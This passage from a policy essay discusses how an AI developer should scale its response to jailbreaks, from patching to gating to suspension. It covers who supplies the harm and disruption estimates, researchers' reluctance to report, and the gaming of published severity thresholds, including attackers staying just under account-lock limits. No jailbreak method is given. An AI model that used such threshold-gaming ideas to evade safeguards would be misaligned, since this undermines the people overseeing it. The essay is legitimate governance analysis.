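However, some harms, such as an engineered pandemic, can't sensibly be given a price. For these, a developer can set a maximum acceptable risk, as Clymer and colleagues do, and choose the mildest response that keeps the risk below it. In *What Price Safety?*, Majone (2002) criticises the precautionary principle as a general approach to regulation because it can distort priorities, but accepts that it has a role when irreversible damage is imminent.

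This exception should apply only when tests show that the jailbreak would substantially help someone cause a specific catastrophic harm, because people can imagine a route from almost any jailbreak to a catastrophe. Strong responses can also lead to catastrophic harm. For example, a suspended model might have helped a hospital network or a power company find a flaw before attackers used it.

### Who supplies the numbers

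A developer's conflict of interest affects its estimates of how disruptive a response would be, as well as its severity ratings. The developer loses revenue when it suspends a model, while people outside the company bear most of the harm from an attack, so it has a reason to overstate the disruption.

Outside testers should therefore also measure how much a gate blocks. Clymer and colleagues say that testers should not own shares in the developer. A stricter rule would count only customers' losses as disruption, not the developer's lost revenue. If lost revenue made up half of the disruption in the invented example, this rule would lower the point at which suspension becomes the best choice from $180 million to $90 million of expected harm a day.

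Governments have the opposite bias. The public will blame an official for an attack that a suspension could have stopped, but probably not for the work that thousands of companies lost during an unnecessary one. Officials therefore shouldn't supply all the numbers either.

### Whether strong responses silence researchers

Researchers may stop reporting jailbreaks if they expect a report to get a model banned. The jailbreaker Pliny gave this as one reason for withholding a finding in July. In the middle row of the example, an open jailbreak does an average of $20 million in harm a day. If a harsh response to one report led the next researcher to stay silent for ten days, the delay would do $200 million in harm, more than the week-long suspension would cost.

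Suspensions may discourage researchers from reporting jailbreaks, which is a good reason to avoid unnecessary ones. But if someone is using a jailbreak to attack hospitals, the developer can't leave it open to keep researchers happy. A better way to reassure them is to publish the response table in advance, so that anyone who reports a minor jailbreak knows the response will be minor. Nobody has measured how much the June suspension reduced reporting.

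### Gaming the thresholds

Published thresholds give people an incentive to argue for the score that leads to the response they want. If CJS-3 triggers gating and CJS-2 doesn't, a developer will be tempted to find reasons for a 2, and an official who wants the model offline will be tempted to argue for a 4.

Smaller steps between responses would reduce the temptation to underrate a jailbreak. In the table, a developer that rates a CJS-3 jailbreak as CJS-2 still has to start a patch immediately, so it gains less than it would if the only choices were suspension and no response. An outside body could also rescore a random sample of past jailbreaks and publish how often the developer had rated them lower than it did. This would expose a developer that regularly gave low ratings, though it might miss a single case.

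Attackers can game thresholds. If they know ten blocked requests will lock an account, they will stop at nine. The developer should therefore publish how it will respond to each severity level, but keep the settings of its detection systems secret and change them from time to time.

A developer without thresholds has even more freedom to choose the response that suits it. If a threshold is published, outsiders can at least see when a jailbreak that scored just below it was later used in an attack, and ask who assigned the score.
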